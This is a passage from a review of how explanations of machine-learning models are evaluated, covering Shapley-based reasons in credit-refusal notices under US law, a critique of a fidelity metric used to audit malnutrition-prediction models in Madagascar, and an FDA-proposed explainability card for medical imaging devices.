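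US law partly determines what a lender's explanation must include. Under Regulation B, lenders state the principal reasons for refusing credit in an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that lenders may not leave out a principal reason but don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

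The interpretation allows several methods of choosing reasons. One method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or just above the passing score. Another is to compare the applicant with the average for all applicants. The regulator withdrew its separate guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but as Shanklin and colleagues note, the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

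*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a procedure for models with many interacting features. The procedure compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It then divides the difference in their risk scores among the features by SHAP's rule, using the single reference applicant in place of background data.

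In a simulated example, a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 25%. One applicant's risk is 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference. After grouping related features, the procedure attributes 59% of this difference to the length of the applicant's credit history and 36% to recent credit inquiries, so those would be the two main reasons for the refusal.

Shanklin and colleagues worked out what fidelity test this procedure implicitly passes. For a notice that lists a fixed number of reasons, the test runs as follows:

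1. Pick a group of factors at random, with very small and very large groups the most likely.
2. Reset those factors to the reference's values and record how far the applicant's risk score falls.
3. Record what share of the notice's reasons was in the group.
4. Repeat over many groups and compute the correlation between the two numbers.

This correlation provably ranks notices in exactly the same order as the average Shapley score of the reasons they list, so the notice that the bank's procedure would choose scores highest. Putting the procedure in this form shows that two of its choices need justification: the reference, and how it divides effects that depend on several factors.

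The legal setting supports a reference close to the passing score. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and the first method in the official interpretation makes the same comparison. A notice is also meant to show applicants where they fell short. The procedure allows a reference this close, but the example uses one far inside the approved group.

Even when the reference applicants are near the passing score, the choice of reference can change the explanation for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available credit. When this applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the refusal. When the same applicant was compared,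 under the same model, with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average, credit use contributed most.

The Shapley division has less support in the legal setting. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together.

| Factor | Shapley score | Fall in risk score if only this factor is reset |
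|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. If the credit use figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than fixing either listed factor. Ranking factors by the last column isn't always better, because two factors that each trigger the same penalty would both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking open.

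Their approach of asking what an explanation claims and who needs it would work equally well for a medical or hiring decision, but their answers about the reference depend on US credit law. Those answers also assume that the model alone makes the decision. If an application passes the model and a loan officer then refuses it, the official interpretation requires reasons from the officer's assessment, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would be the wrong one to send.

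### Food security in Madagascar

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* audits explanations of models that predict chronic malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar. The data consist of 253 records with 83 features. The classes are "alarming" (114 records), "precarious" (85), "critical" (51) and "acceptable" (3). The researchers explained 30 test records with SHAP and LIME, replaced the top k features with their averages, and calculated

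fidelity at k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top k features)| / |f(x)|

where f is the model's output. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If removing the features changes nothing, the score is 1. If the output falls to zero, the score is 0. A high score therefore means that the top features made little difference, but the paper reads it as meaning that they mattered. It also observes that very confident models push the score towards 1 because their outputs barely move, which is correct for the formula and contradicts the paper's own reading.

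The results look very different when the scores are read in the right direction. On the neural network, LIME's score of 0.984 at k = 3 means that removing its top three features changed the output by only 1.6% on average, yet the paper takes this score as proof that those features are important. SHAP did better, since its lower score of 0.839 corresponds to a change of 16.1%. The gap also shows that the network's high confidence can't be the only reason the output changed so little when LIME's features were removed.

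On XGBoost, SHAP scored 0.620 and LIME scored about the same, whether the researchers removed three features or 82. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence and conclude that the score can no longer be used to tell good explanations from bad ones. A simpler explanation is that both explainers may have found the few features that mattered, since by the score's formula, removing the top three features changed the output by 38% on average and removing 79 more added nothing. Removing random features as a control would help to confirm this, but the audit didn't include that test.

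The audit then averages fidelity over the five values of k, and averages the result with robustness to get a Trust Score. Robustness is 1 minus the average difference between explanations before and after adding noise to the input. The last column of the table shows the Trust Score recalculated with the average change in output in place of the published fidelity, so that higher is better for both parts of the score.

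| Model and explainer | Robustness | Average change in output | Published Trust Score | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 20% | 0.850 | 0.55 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 12% | 0.812 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 38% | 0.799 | 0.68 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 19% | 0.756 | 0.44 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 24% | 0.729 | 0.47 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 38% | 0.640 | 0.52 |

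With the direction corrected, LIME on the neural network drops from second place to last. The paper's finding that regularisation (training constraints that reduce overfitting) improves every Trust Score also no longer holds, since three of the six scores fall by 0.02 to 0.06 and three barely change.

Even with the direction corrected, the Trust Score averages fidelity and robustness, so perfect robustness can make up for having no fidelity. An explainer that always listed the same irrelevant features would have a published score of 1, the maximum, and a recalculated score of 0.5, which would still beat three of the six real combinations. SHAP's robustness on XGBoost has a related problem, because SHAP gave every feature a score of zero for some records. The audit adds the same tiny constant to every score, so two of these empty explanations count as identical and perfectly robust.

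The reversal follows from the formula's arithmetic, so it would affect anyone who reused the formula on other data. The audit tested 30 records from one small dataset, which makes it a poor guide to choosing an explainer elsewhere. It also provides almost no evidence about explanations of the "acceptable" class, which was so small that two of the five cross-validation folds had no examples of it.

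### A reporting card for explanations

Reporting each criterion separately avoids the averaging problem. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes an "explainability card" for medical devices that does this. The first half of the card describes the method, its intended users and task, its known limitations and its validation. The second half reports four criteria: consistency (the paper's term for robustness), plausibility, fidelity and usefulness (whether clinicians work better or faster with the explanation).

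They demonstrated the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion at a known location. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to measure their effect, did better on plausibility and fidelity than Eigen CAM, which summarises the main patterns in the network's activity. The similarity of the heatmaps varied noticeably with radiation dose and image rotation, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable.

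One of Lago and colleagues' fidelity tests randomises the network's weights. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. Another test masks the region that the heatmap marks most strongly. In their example of higher fidelity, masking changed the heatmap a lot but left the prediction unchanged. That result would fail a label-flip test, because the network reached the same answer without the region. A fidelity entry on the card therefore means little unless it describes the test.

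The order of the tests is a more serious problem. Lago and colleagues want a method to pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before clinicians evaluate it. They also point out that a heatmap highlighting patient information in the background of a scan can be faithful to a flawed classifier. An explainer that exposed such a flaw could fail the plausibility test and never reach the clinicians, even though a hospital would need to know about the flaw. Testing fidelity first would avoid this.

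The card could be used for credit or security with few changes, and Lago and colleagues intend it to apply broadly. It leaves passing scores to each application. Their demonstration did not involve clinicians, so it provides no evidence about usefulness. It tested one detector on synthetic images, so a hospital can't use the results to decide which heatmap to trust for real patients.
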